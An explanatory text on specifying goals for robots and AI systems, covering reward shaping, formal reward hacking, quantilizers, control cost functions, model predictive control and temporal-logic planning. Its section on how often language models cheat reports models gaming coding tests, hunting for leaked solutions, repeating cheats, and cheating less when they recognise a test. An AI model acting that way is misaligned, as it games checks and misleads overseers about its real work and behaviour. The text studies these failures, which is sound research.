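These designers had a reason to keep the collision penalty low. A learner that still drives badly may respond to a heavy penalty by never moving, and then it learns nothing more. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the collision penalty gradually to its true value. The gradual increase is also a form of shaping, but it is temporary, so the final training uses the true reward.

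Even with the right penalty, a reward can measure progress badly. If it uses the obvious measure, the fraction of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores as well as one that cancels half its trips and completes the others, although the researchers would much prefer the second for their own commutes. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, as some government agencies already do for small risks of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

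All eight publications whose authors described their design process used rewards designed by trial and error, which can fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm (see the section on how well people write specifications). Trial and error may also explain why Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes, since designers would have noticed them and adjusted the reward.

There is little sign that practice has changed since. According to Parr's slides, everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper, but none of the eight driving papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied closely mentions that paper's guarantee, even though they came out some twenty years later. In 2023 *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, reported that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics still relied on simple, direct shaping without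 the guarantee. This finding is about robotics in general, so driving researchers may have become more careful, but it fits the survey better than Parr's remark does.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Failures like the pacing robot's are called *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well on the written reward but does poorly at the intended goal. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed formula. In the best-known case, from 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. In 2022 Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed rewards for nine settings and found hacking in five.

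Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under a proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π′ to π improves the proxy score but makes the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and improving the proxy score never makes the true result worse.

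Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point for the attic only, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, because the kitchen alone can't be worth more to the owner than a room that earns a proxy point.

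The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans the attic if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The owner values the first at 1 and the second at 0.5, but the proxy assigns them 0 and 0.5, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when all stochastic policies are available, any two rewards form a hackable pair unless both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return and so gives no guidance. Each policy is a point in a space whose coordinates are the discounted action frequencies from the last section, and a reward is a direction in which returns rise. In every other case, the two rewards have different directions, so from any point in the interior a small step can raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other. This step leads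 to another available policy because the robot can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any way.

The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, meaning all those whose proxy return is within some small distance of the best, because that set also leaves room for a small step in every direction. It holds for nearly deterministic policies too.

The definition is strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive. It counts any pair of policies, including ones that training would never find. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but Skalse and colleagues note that a robot is unlikely to find that policy. They also say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking. Their statement that learned rewards "cannot be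 safely optimized" is therefore stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem does rule out a guarantee based on the reward alone, so any guarantee has to depend on which policies the robot can choose, how hard it optimises, or how it interprets the reward.

### Three ways to use a flawed reward

The first option is to restrict the policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this result, because the theorem fails if the points for all the policies lie on one line. The theorem is also of little practical help, since engineers who don't know the true reward can't check whether they have found such a proxy.

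Sometimes a much smaller set of policies is enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable relative to two policies, the proxy's best policy and a reference policy. A hospital that already has a robot that works tolerably well may care most about this comparison. With the old robot's policy as the reference, a higher proxy score for the new policy would mean that it is no worse than the old one, though not that it is good.

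The second option is to limit the optimisation. As engineers optimise a proxy, the true return often rises at first and then suddenly collapses while the proxy score keeps climbing, so stopping early can help. The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is more systematic. The robot considers the plans that a trusted operator might have chosen and picks one at random from, say, the top 10% by proxy score, rather than always taking the highest-scoring plan. This makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it was with the operator. If the operator would make a disastrous choice once in 100,000 trips, the robot makes it at most once in 10,000, however high its proxy score. However, the robot also passes over most of the unusually good plans, and a rare disaster may still be too frequent.

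The third option is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designers want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed this approach, called *inverse reward design*, in 2017. The robot assumes that the reward led to good behaviour in the places the designers had in mind, and infers which goals would have led them to write it.

Suppose the engineers designed the reward for the ground floor, which has no isolation rooms, and the robot is now on the second floor, where a route through an isolation room would save 2 points' worth of time. The reward contains no penalty for entering isolation rooms, so a robot that took it literally would use the short cut. But the engineers would probably have written the same reward whether or not they minded the robot entering these rooms, because a penalty would have made no difference on the ground floor. The missing penalty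 is therefore not evidence either way, and the robot must rely on its prior belief. If it believes there is a 10% chance that the hospital would count such a visit as a loss of 50 points, the short cut is worth 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3 points on average, and the robot should take the longer route.

With this method, someone still has to include isolation rooms in the list of things the hospital might care about and choose the prior probabilities. If the robot is unsure about too many things, it may hardly move. It could also ask about what it is unsure of. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, uses the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie that knew it was uncertain could have asked whether he meant food as well. Van Roy concludes that systems should keep learning about the reward while they act, but adds that this still needs methods that scale.

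### How often language models cheat

Reward hacking is now a practical problem for developers of language models. To train a model to write software, they often give it a real program with a known fault and a description of the problem. The reward is 1 if the repaired program passes a set of hidden tests and 0 otherwise. No person has to judge the result, so developers can train on a very large number of tasks. But passing the tests is only a proxy for a correct repair. A model may also pass by altering the tests, writing code that handles only the tested cases, or finding the official solution on the computer.

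Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked for the last of these on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux. Such projects record every change, and a carelessly prepared training task can leave the later fix in that record. Gui removed the fix, blocked the network and ran each model three times per task. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, typically after an honest attempt at the task had stalled. The models searched the project's history first, then the raw storage beneath it, and finally the rest of the disk. They rarely searched for the fix on the easier problems.

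Gui believes that the models learned this in training environments that did leak the answer. That would explain why different models use similar commands, but Gui tested only finished models, so the experiment can't confirm the cause. The count also includes some actions that an honest programmer might take, such as listing the installed libraries. Since there was nothing to find, Gui measured attempts rather than successes.

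The rates reported in other studies vary widely. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that overlapped with the training data. The seven agents it tested hacked the reward in 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) to 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) of cases, and five of them did so more than half the time. Prompts that stressed the validity of the results did not reliably reduce the hacking. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found lower rates for most models on 97 tasks. Claude Opus and Sonnet reached their answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and GPT-Sol did so in half of its runs. The researchers checked all 63 such verdicts for Sonnet and GPT-Sol by hand and upheld them.

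These figures can't be combined into one rate, partly because the tasks differ in how tempting they are. Within *BAITBENCH*, the rate was 82.5% for one kind of task and 16.3% for another. The studies also count different things. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, most of the cases were answers that matched the reference but didn't appear in anything the agent had run or read. The model may have recalled some of these answers from its training text, and Gui counts such recall as honest work.

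Within one long run, hacking tends to persist. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering the earlier games, with the solution hidden where they could find it. Two models never cheated. The other three often played several games before discovering how to cheat, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. A test with only one game per run would have missed much of the cheating.

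The newest models seem to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A month earlier, a researcher had tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of tasks with built-in temptations to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model.

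Part of this improvement may come from recognising tests. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work, and the author calls it very tentative. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed speed test, Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test timed. The author's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. (Whether models come to seek reward itself is a separate question, for the section on what trained systems pursue.)

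## Cost functions and constraints in control

The engineers give the hospital robot's steering controller a *model*, a formula that predicts the next state from the present state and the action. The controller uses the model to calculate which actions will have the lowest cost, rather than learning by trial and error. A badly chosen cost produces bad steering, just as a badly chosen reward produces bad routes. The controller can also fail because it has an inaccurate model or plans only a few seconds ahead.

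### The linear-quadratic regulator

Suppose the robot should follow a line along the middle of a corridor. Let x be its distance from the line in metres and u the sideways correction it makes in one step, so that its next distance is

x′ = x + u.

The engineers want the robot to stay near the line without steering harder than it has to. They add up the squared error and the squared effort over all future steps, with weights q and r:

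cost = Σ (qx² + ru²).

The controller that minimises this cost is called a *linear-quadratic regulator* because the model is linear and the cost is quadratic. Engineers like squares partly because they make the problem exactly solvable, but squaring also affects the goal. Being a metre off the line for one step adds as much to the cost as being 10 cm off for 100 steps, whether or not the hospital considers the two equally bad.

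To find the best correction, set q = 1 and suppose that the lowest possible cost from x onwards is Px² for some number P. The controller then has to minimise this step's cost plus the lowest cost from the next position:

x² + ru² + P(x + u)².

The slope with respect to u is zero at u = −kx, where k = P/(r + P) is the *gain*. Substituting this back gives P² − P − r = 0, which determines P. Here are the results for two effort weights, for a robot that starts 1 m from the line:

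| Effort weight r | P | Gain k | Distance after 5 steps | Steps until within 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 0.8 cm | 5 |
| 100 | 10.51 | 0.095 | 61 cm | 47 |

Both controllers are optimal and fit the instruction "stay near the line without steering too hard". One is brisk and the other sluggish because the instruction doesn't specify how heavily to weight error relative to effort. Only the ratio of the weights matters, since doubling both leaves the gain unchanged. Engineers usually choose a ratio by trying several and watching how the robot behaves.

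### The horizon is part of the goal

*Model predictive control* can take account of constraints such as a speed limit or a wall, which the linear-quadratic regulator cannot. At every step, the controller finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions over the next N steps that respects the constraints. It carries out only the first action, measures where the robot is now, and plans again. Like a discount factor, the *horizon* N limits how much the future counts, but the controller completely ignores everything after the last step.

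Suppose the floor is a grid of one-metre squares, and the cost of each step, in points, is the robot's distance from its target afterwards, counted along the grid. The target is three squares to the east, but a row of parked beds is in the way, so the robot has to go two squares north, three east and two south. Its distances from the target after each of the seven steps are 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 19 points. Standing still adds 3 points per step.

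| Horizon | Cost of standing still | Cost of going round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 9 | 13 |
| 6 steps | 18 | 19 |
| 7 steps | 21 | 19 |
| 10 steps | 30 | 19 |

With a horizon of six steps or fewer, the lowest-cost plan is to stand still. The controller replans after each step, but nothing has changed, so the robot stays in front of the beds forever. The cost function isn't at fault, because it works with a horizon of seven.

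One remedy is a longer horizon, but this gives the controller more to calculate many times a second. Another is a *terminal cost*, an estimate of the cost of the rest of the trip after the plan ends. If the estimate is exact, even a horizon of one step is enough. Standing still costs 3 points now and 19 later, while stepping north costs 4 now and 15 later, so the controller steps north. As with potentials in reward shaping, a rough estimate such as the length of the remaining route on a floor plan is often good enough. For one class of control problems, Grüne and Zanon (2026) ask whether an easily computed terminal cost can guarantee that the system settles near its target.

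A short horizon can leave a robot standing still, and it can also make a stable system unstable. In one stable linear system with two state variables, a controller with a five-step horizon makes the error grow by 31% per step in the long run. With the same weights and a seven-step horizon, the error shrinks by 1% per step, and with an unlimited horizon it shrinks by 34%.

### When no horizon is long enough

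Sometimes the cost itself keeps a controller from reaching its goal. A robot with two driven wheels can go forwards and turn, but it can't slide sideways. Suppose it has stopped a few centimetres to the left of its charging dock, facing the right way. Researchers had already proved that with a quadratic cost and no terminal cost or constraint, the controller's best plan may be to stay put, however long its horizon. *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles* (Rosenfelder, Ebel and colleagues, 2022) extended the proof to cars and to robots with trailers.

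A rough calculation shows why. To shift sideways, the robot has to drive forward a small distance a and turn by a small angle b, which moves it sideways by about ab. During the manoeuvre, this adds about a² + b² to the squared errors, which is at least 2ab. If the robot is y metres from the dock, the shift reduces the squared error by only about 2yab. When y is small enough, the manoeuvre adds more squared error than it removes. A longer horizon gives the robot more time to benefit from the shift, so the distance below which this happens gets smaller, but it doesn't reach zero.

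The remedy is a cost with different exponents for different errors, so that close to the target a sideways error is penalized more than an error the robot can correct directly. *Optimization Based Solutions for Control and State Estimation in Non-holonomic Mobile Robots* (2018) compares this kind of cost with a quadratic one in a simulation where the controllers plan 37 quarter-second steps ahead. Both controllers brought the robot close to its target, but only the one with the non-quadratic cost reached it. This is a problem for practitioners because, as Rosenfelder and colleagues write, applications almost universally use quadratic costs, and the usual response to poor performance is to plan further ahead.

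### The price of a safety margin

A *hard constraint* rules out every plan that breaks it, however low the plan's cost. It can therefore express a strict priority, which a weighted sum of rewards generally can't. A *penalty* adds to the cost of a plan that breaks a rule, so the controller will break the rule whenever doing so reduces the other costs by more than the penalty.

For example, suppose the robot should stay 1 m away from people, and each second of delay costs 1 point. In a wide corridor, passing a visitor at the full distance delays it by 2 seconds. Coming δ metres too close reduces the delay to 2(1 − δ)² seconds. The engineers could charge σ points per metre of intrusion, or σ times its square. The controller then minimises the delay plus the penalty, which gives these distances:

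| σ | Distance kept with penalty σδ | Distance kept with penalty σδ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 cm | 33 cm |
| 2 | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| 4 | 100 cm | 67 cm |
| 100 | 100 cm | 98 cm |

Once σ reaches 4, the first penalty has the same effect as a hard constraint, because coming closer never saves more than 4 points per metre. The squared penalty never quite has that effect, because it adds almost nothing for the first centimetre of intrusion.

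This rate of saving is the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*. In *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013) use the theorem that, in convex problems, a linear penalty reproduces the hard constraint exactly if σ is greater than the largest multiplier. For a controller, this is the largest multiplier across all the situations in which it can meet the constraints. They add that engineers generally don't know this number in advance, so they tune σ.

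Relying on a few tests is therefore risky. Suppose that near the lift, staying a full metre away from people makes the robot miss its ride, so the delay is 10(1 − δ)² seconds instead of 2(1 − δ)². The largest saving is now 20 points per metre. With σ = 4, the robot passes people at 20 cm, although the same penalty kept it a full metre away in the corridor. The low crash penalties in the driving rewards described earlier could be outweighed in the same way.

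Hard constraints have a different weakness, which is that they can leave the optimisation problem with no solution. If a visitor steps out of a doorway 60 cm in front of the robot, every plan breaks the rule about keeping a metre away, even standing still. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that the controller then can't provide any action, so an auxiliary controller has to take over. A disturbance, an inaccurate model or an error in the estimated position can also make the problem unsolvable.

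Engineers therefore often keep hard constraints for the motors, whose limits are physical anyway, and use penalties for distances and positions. The penalties then determine which rule the robot breaks when it can't follow them all. Suppose the robot has to pass between a visitor and a glass cabinet, and should stay 1 m from the visitor and 50 cm from the cabinet, but has only 1.2 m of total clearance, 30 cm too little. With linear penalties and a higher weight on the visitor's distance, it stays 1 m from the visitor and passes 20 cm from the cabinet. With equally weighted squared penalties, it splits the shortfall and passes 85 cm from the visitor and 35 cm from the cabinet. An engineer who thinks of both rules as inviolable may never have decided which of these outcomes to prefer.

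### Optimal controllers without a margin

No model is exact. If the corridor robot's wheels respond m times as strongly as the model predicts, its distance from the line becomes (1 − mk)x after each step. With a gain k of 0.618, the distance still shrinks for any m below 3.2. Linear-quadratic regulators that work in continuous time are guaranteed to remain stable however much stronger the response is than predicted, and also if it is weaker, down to half the predicted strength.

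This guarantee assumes that the controller knows the exact state. Real robots estimate the state from noisy sensors, commonly with a *Kalman filter*, which minimizes the average squared error of the estimates for the noise that the engineers assume. In 1978 John Doyle showed by counterexample that a linear-quadratic regulator has no guaranteed margin when it works from such estimates.

His example is a system with two state variables and one motor that is unstable without control. Let q be the weight on error when effort has a weight of 1, and let σ now stand for the assumed strength of the disturbances when sensor noise has a strength of 1. The controlled system can be stable only if

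m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

With q = σ = 1, the system becomes unstable if the motor is 5.6% stronger than in the model. With q = σ = 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. The regulator and the filter are optimal in both cases, but only for one exact model, and the cost does not account for how well the controller would work on a slightly different one. Doyle noted that engineers had often regarded a low weight on effort and a high assumed disturbance as ways to make a controller less sensitive, but here they make it more sensitive.

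He also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise as a remedy. If the designers of the same system assume that all disturbances enter through the motor, with q = σ = 1, the system tolerates a motor up to 8% stronger than in the model. If they assume disturbances a million times as intense, it tolerates a motor up to six times as strong. The estimates get worse for the robot's actual noise, because the filter now gives too much weight to the sensor readings. Designers who do this put a false assumption into the model to get robustness that they left out of the cost function.

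Robust control makes that property explicit. Engineers describe a family of models, for example all those in which the motor is up to 20% stronger or weaker than expected, and look for one controller that works for all of them. They usually have to accept somewhat worse performance on the most likely model. This addresses Doyle's example well, but the guarantee covers only the deviations the engineers included, so a controller designed to tolerate a stronger motor may still fail when a wheel comes loose.

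### Optimal for some cost

In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which costs, if any, make a given control law optimal, reversing the usual problem of finding the optimal law for a given cost. He proved that a stable law is optimal for some cost if and only if the absolute value of its *return difference* is at least one at every frequency. Roughly, this means that feedback never amplifies the effect of variations in the components. In this setting, optimality therefore provides some protection against such variations, and it gives regulators that know the exact state their generous stability margins.

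But being optimal for some cost is a weak requirement for a control law. In the corridor example, the equation for P gives k = 1/P, so every gain between 0 and 1 is optimal for some effort weight. That includes a gain of 0.001, with which the robot would need about 4,600 steps to get from 1 m to within 1 cm of the line. *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025) describes a similar family of control laws for wheeled robots. Every law in the family brings the robot to the target, and each minimises its own cost, which penalises both errors and effort as a sensible cost should. Two parameters determine how hard the robot drives and turns, and they can be any positive numbers.

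If the cost may also contain products of error and effort, optimality means nothing at all. Take any law u = −kx and the quadratic cost

(u + kx)² = u² + 2kxu + k²x².

The law makes this cost zero, which is the lowest possible value. For k = −0.1, the "optimal" law steers the robot away from the line and increases its distance by 10% at every step.

Practical doubts about optimal control are almost as old as Kalman's question. In *Good, bad, or optimal?*, Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971) argued that optimal control with a quadratic cost was usually not feasible for industrial plants, and could have serious defects even when it was feasible. Whether an engineer should care that a controller is optimal depends on how she chose the cost. If she adjusted the weights until the robot moved well, her evidence for the controller is the robot's movement rather than the controller's optimality.

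One way to copy a skilled driver is to solve the inverse problem of working out what cost the driver minimises. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) notes that this problem has no unique answer, since multiplying all the cost's weights by the same number leaves the controller unchanged. According to *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026), when a system has fewer motors than state variables, the weights can also change in other ways without affecting the behaviour, so trajectories alone can't identify them. Two costs that fit everything the driver did may still lead to different actions once the vehicle carries a heavier load.

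### Getting the weights from people

If nobody can say what the weights should be, engineers can fit them to people's choices between pairs of trajectories, as they do with learned rewards. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) fits a quadratic cost this way and uses it in a predictive controller. The test system was three masses joined by springs, with the controller pushing the outer two.

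In the first experiment, the choices came from a hidden quadratic cost. After 1,000 comparisons, the learned cost predicted 99.8% of the choices in new pairs. Because the inverse problem is ambiguous, the learned weights didn't necessarily resemble the true ones, but a controller that used the learned cost did only 1.3% worse on average than one that used the true cost.

The second experiment shows what happens when a preference is missing. The hidden rule favoured trajectories that settled quickly and broke ties in favour of the smaller peak force. The researchers also removed the first experiment's force limit of 1. With 1,000 comparisons, the controller typically settled in 8 steps, with an average peak force of 2.4. Without the tie-breaker, it settled in 5 steps, but the peak force rose to 6.4. A hospital that compared only delivery times might get a robot that accelerates as hard as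 its motors allow.

Both experiments used formulas to make the choices, so the results show that the fitting works, but not that people judge trajectories consistently. People also tire of comparing trajectories. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) extends the approach by asking a person about pairs of trajectories during learning.

Another approach lets passengers describe what they want in words. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026), the language model GPT-4o-mini set six weights in a simulated car's cost function, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The weights covered speed, smoothness, position in the lane and collision risk. For "I'm feeling dizzy", the model raised the weights on gentle acceleration and steering. For "I am running super late, be super fast", it lowered them and increased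 the target speed from 10 to 15 metres per second. The passenger has to approve a plain-language description of the change before it takes effect.

The model also set weights based on descriptions of the traffic situation. One description included an instruction to put safety before progress. With the resulting weights, the car waited for another vehicle that would not give way, but was slow to pick up speed after merging. A second description stated that the car had already joined the lane and "no immediate collision risk is present". When the car used the weights from this description from the start of the manoeuvre, before it had merged, it crashed.

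The weight on risk had fallen only from 8 to 5, but the weight on speed had risen from 3 to 7, so the ratio of the risk weight to the speed weight had fallen by almost three quarters. The cost function also included a very large fixed penalty, which the language model couldn't change, for any trajectory with a collision probability above 5%, but this did not prevent the crash. One possible reason is that the penalty is the same for a probability of 6% as for 90%, so it doesn't help the controller choose between trajectories when all the ones it considers are above the threshold. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues avoided the crash by switching from the first set of weights to the second after the merge. That works if something reliably detects when the merge is over, and in their experiments the descriptions were still written text.

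*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates safety from preference more strictly. Its controller learns how much weight a passenger gives to three aspects of the ride, but the weight on collision risk stays fixed. A separate safety supervisor checks the result. The fixed weight protects passengers only if the learned weights can't all grow together. If all three doubled, collision risk would count for half as much relative to them.

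## Goal states and temporal-logic formulas in planning

The steering controller decides how to move along a corridor, and the task planner decides which errand comes next. For the planner, engineers usually describe the hospital as a list of *facts*, each either true or false, and a list of actions that change them. In the standard form, known as STRIPS, each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before the robot can take it, and lists of the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The action leaves all other facts unchanged.

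Here is a small model of the insulin delivery:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Robot in pharmacy, insulin in pharmacy | Insulin on robot | Insulin in pharmacy |
| Go to corridor | Robot in pharmacy | Robot in corridor | Robot in pharmacy, fire door shut |
| Shut fire door | Robot in corridor | Fire door shut | |
| Go to ward 3 | Robot in corridor | Robot on ward 3 | Robot in corridor |
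| Unload | Robot on ward 3, insulin on robot | Insulin on ward 3 | Insulin on robot |

At the start, the robot and the insulin are in the pharmacy and the fire door is shut. The goal is also a set of facts, here just "insulin on ward 3", and a plan is correct if every fact in the goal is true at the end. The shortest correct plan is to load the insulin, go to the corridor, go to ward 3 and unload, but this plan leaves the fire door open.

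### What a goal state leaves out

Only the last state matters for this kind of goal. Two plans that end in the same state are equally correct, even if one takes the robot through the operating theatre. The goal also doesn't constrain any fact it doesn't mention. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a side effect as any state change that results from the plan but is not explicitly part of the goal. The shortest plan has four: the robot is no longer in the pharmacy, the robot is on ward 3, the insulin is no longer in the pharmacy, and the fire door is no longer shut.

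A planner can search for the plan with the fewest side effects, and would then take the extra step of shutting the fire door. But counting side effects equally gives leaving the door open the same weight as removing the insulin from the pharmacy, which is the purpose of the errand.

Klassen and colleagues therefore also measure how a plan affects others. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter those squares. The direct route makes three goals unreachable, because it cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that includes cleaning makes only one goal unreachable, although the raccoon must find a new path to its fountain. To use this method, a hospital would have to list what nurses, porters and visitors may want to do after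 the robot has passed.

### Constraints on the whole trajectory

Planning problems are commonly written in a language called PDDL. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended it so that a goal can refer to the whole trajectory. These are the main additions, where φ and ψ stand for conditions on a single state:

| Constraint | A trajectory satisfies it if | Hospital example |
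|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | The robot is outside the operating theatre |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | The robot is at the disinfection station |
| within t φ | φ is true in some state no later than t | The insulin is on ward 3 |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | The fire door is open |
| sometime-before φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ was true earlier | Before the robot is on the isolation ward, it is at the disinfection station |
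| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later | After the fire door is open, it is shut |

At-most-once limits the number of stretches during which a condition holds, but not their length, so a robot that opens the fire door and never shuts it satisfies the constraint. Also adding the constraint in the last row rules this out. In a STRIPS model, the limit in "within" counts plan steps rather than minutes, so rolling through a doorway counts as much as waiting for the lift.

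PDDL3 also has *preferences*, which a plan may violate for a penalty. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) gives an example with three preferences, whose penalties are 10, 5 and 1 points. A plan that violates the first and third has a total penalty of 11 points, so it is worse than one that violates the second and third, which has a total of 6.

A preference is either satisfied or violated, so the penalty for a plan depends on how an engineer groups her wishes into preferences. Gerevini and Long illustrate this with tourists who should all see Paris. If "every tourist visits Paris" is a single preference, the penalty is the same whether one tourist misses out or all of them do. Making each tourist's visit a separate preference causes the penalty to grow with every tourist who misses out. If a hospital treated "all 30 lunches arrive warm" as one preference,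 a single cold lunch would incur the full penalty, and letting the other 29 go cold would add nothing to it.

### Linear temporal logic

The PDDL3 constraints are a selection from *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for describing computer programs. PDDL3 allows only a few fixed combinations of its operators, but in LTL they can be nested freely. An LTL formula consists of facts, the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), and two temporal operators:

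- *next φ* is true at a step if φ is true at the following step.
- *φ until ψ* is true at a step if ψ is true then or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

Two common abbreviations are *eventually φ*, which stands for "true until φ", and *always φ*, which stands for "not eventually not φ". A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trajectory's first step.

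Suppose, for example, that a delivery has five steps. "Insulin" means "the insulin is on the robot", and "ward 3" means "the robot is on ward 3".

| Step | Robot's position | Insulin | next ward 3 | eventually ward 3 | insulin until ward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Charging station | No | No | Yes | No |
| 1 | Pharmacy | No | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | Pharmacy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Corridor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
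| 4 | Ward 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column is easiest to fill in from the bottom. At step 4 the robot is on ward 3, so the formula is true. At steps 3 and 2 the insulin is on the robot and the formula is true one step later, so it is true at those steps too. At steps 1 and 0 the robot has no insulin and is not on ward 3, so the formula is false.

The trajectory as a whole therefore violates "insulin until ward 3", although the robot has done nothing wrong. The formula requires the insulin to be on the robot from the very first step. If the engineer only means that the robot must not put the insulin down on the way, she can write

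always (insulin → (insulin until ward 3)).

This is true of the trajectory, because the last column contains a "yes" at each step where the insulin is on the robot. (People often misread such formulas, as the section on how well people write specifications describes.)

Now suppose the robot must never enter the operating theatre, must not go to ward 3 before it has the insulin, and must get to ward 3 in the end. As a formula, this task is

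(always ¬theatre) ∧ (¬ward 3 until insulin) ∧ (eventually ward 3).

The robot is never in the theatre. The insulin is on board at step 2, and the robot is not on ward 3 at step 0 or step 1. It reaches ward 3 at step 4. All three parts are true, so the trajectory satisfies the formula.

### Trajectories that end and trajectories that don't

"Always ¬theatre" is a *safety* property. If the robot violates it, it does so at a particular step, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Eventually ward 3" is a *liveness* property. If the trajectory never ends, no finite part of it can prove a violation, because the robot may still arrive.

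Pnueli's logic describes infinite trajectories, which suit systems meant to run indefinitely. Plans normally end, and De Giacomo and Vardi explain in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that the same formula can mean something quite different on a finite trajectory. On an infinite trajectory, "always eventually at the charging station" means that the robot returns there again and again. On a finite one, it means only that the robot is there at the last step, which is also what "eventually always at the charging station" means on a finite trajectory.

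Interpreting a temporal-logic formula over finite trajectories can make a sensible task impossible. If a security robot has to patrol two wards, an engineer might write "always eventually ward 3, and always eventually ward 4". The robot can satisfy this on an infinite trajectory by alternating between the wards. On a finite trajectory, "always eventually" requires a condition to hold at the last step, so the robot would have to be on both wards at once.

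"Next" causes a similar problem. The last step of a finite trajectory has no next step, so "next φ" is false there for any φ. The rule "always, if the robot is docked, then next it is docked" is therefore false of every finite trajectory that ends at the dock. The *weak next* operator avoids this because it is automatically true at the last step.

Many planning tools were built to interpret formulas over either finite or infinite trajectories. One way to move formulas between the two kinds of tool is to use only those whose truth does not change when a finite trajectory continues forever in an agreed way. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) extends this approach to a richer logic.

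LTL also cannot express some properties of finite trajectories, such as having an even number of steps. De Giacomo and Vardi propose a more expressive logic that can express this property and takes essentially no more computation to reason with.

### From a formula to an automaton

A planner that searches step by step needs to know which parts of the formula the robot has already dealt with. It can keep track of this with an *automaton*, a small machine that changes state as it reads the trajectory. For the robot's task, four states are enough:

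| Automaton state | What has happened so far | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | No insulin yet | B when the insulin is on the robot; "failed" if the robot reaches ward 3 first |
| B | The robot has had the insulin | C when the robot reaches ward 3 |
| C (accepting) | The robot has reached ward 3 | Stays in C |
| Failed | The robot has broken a rule | None |

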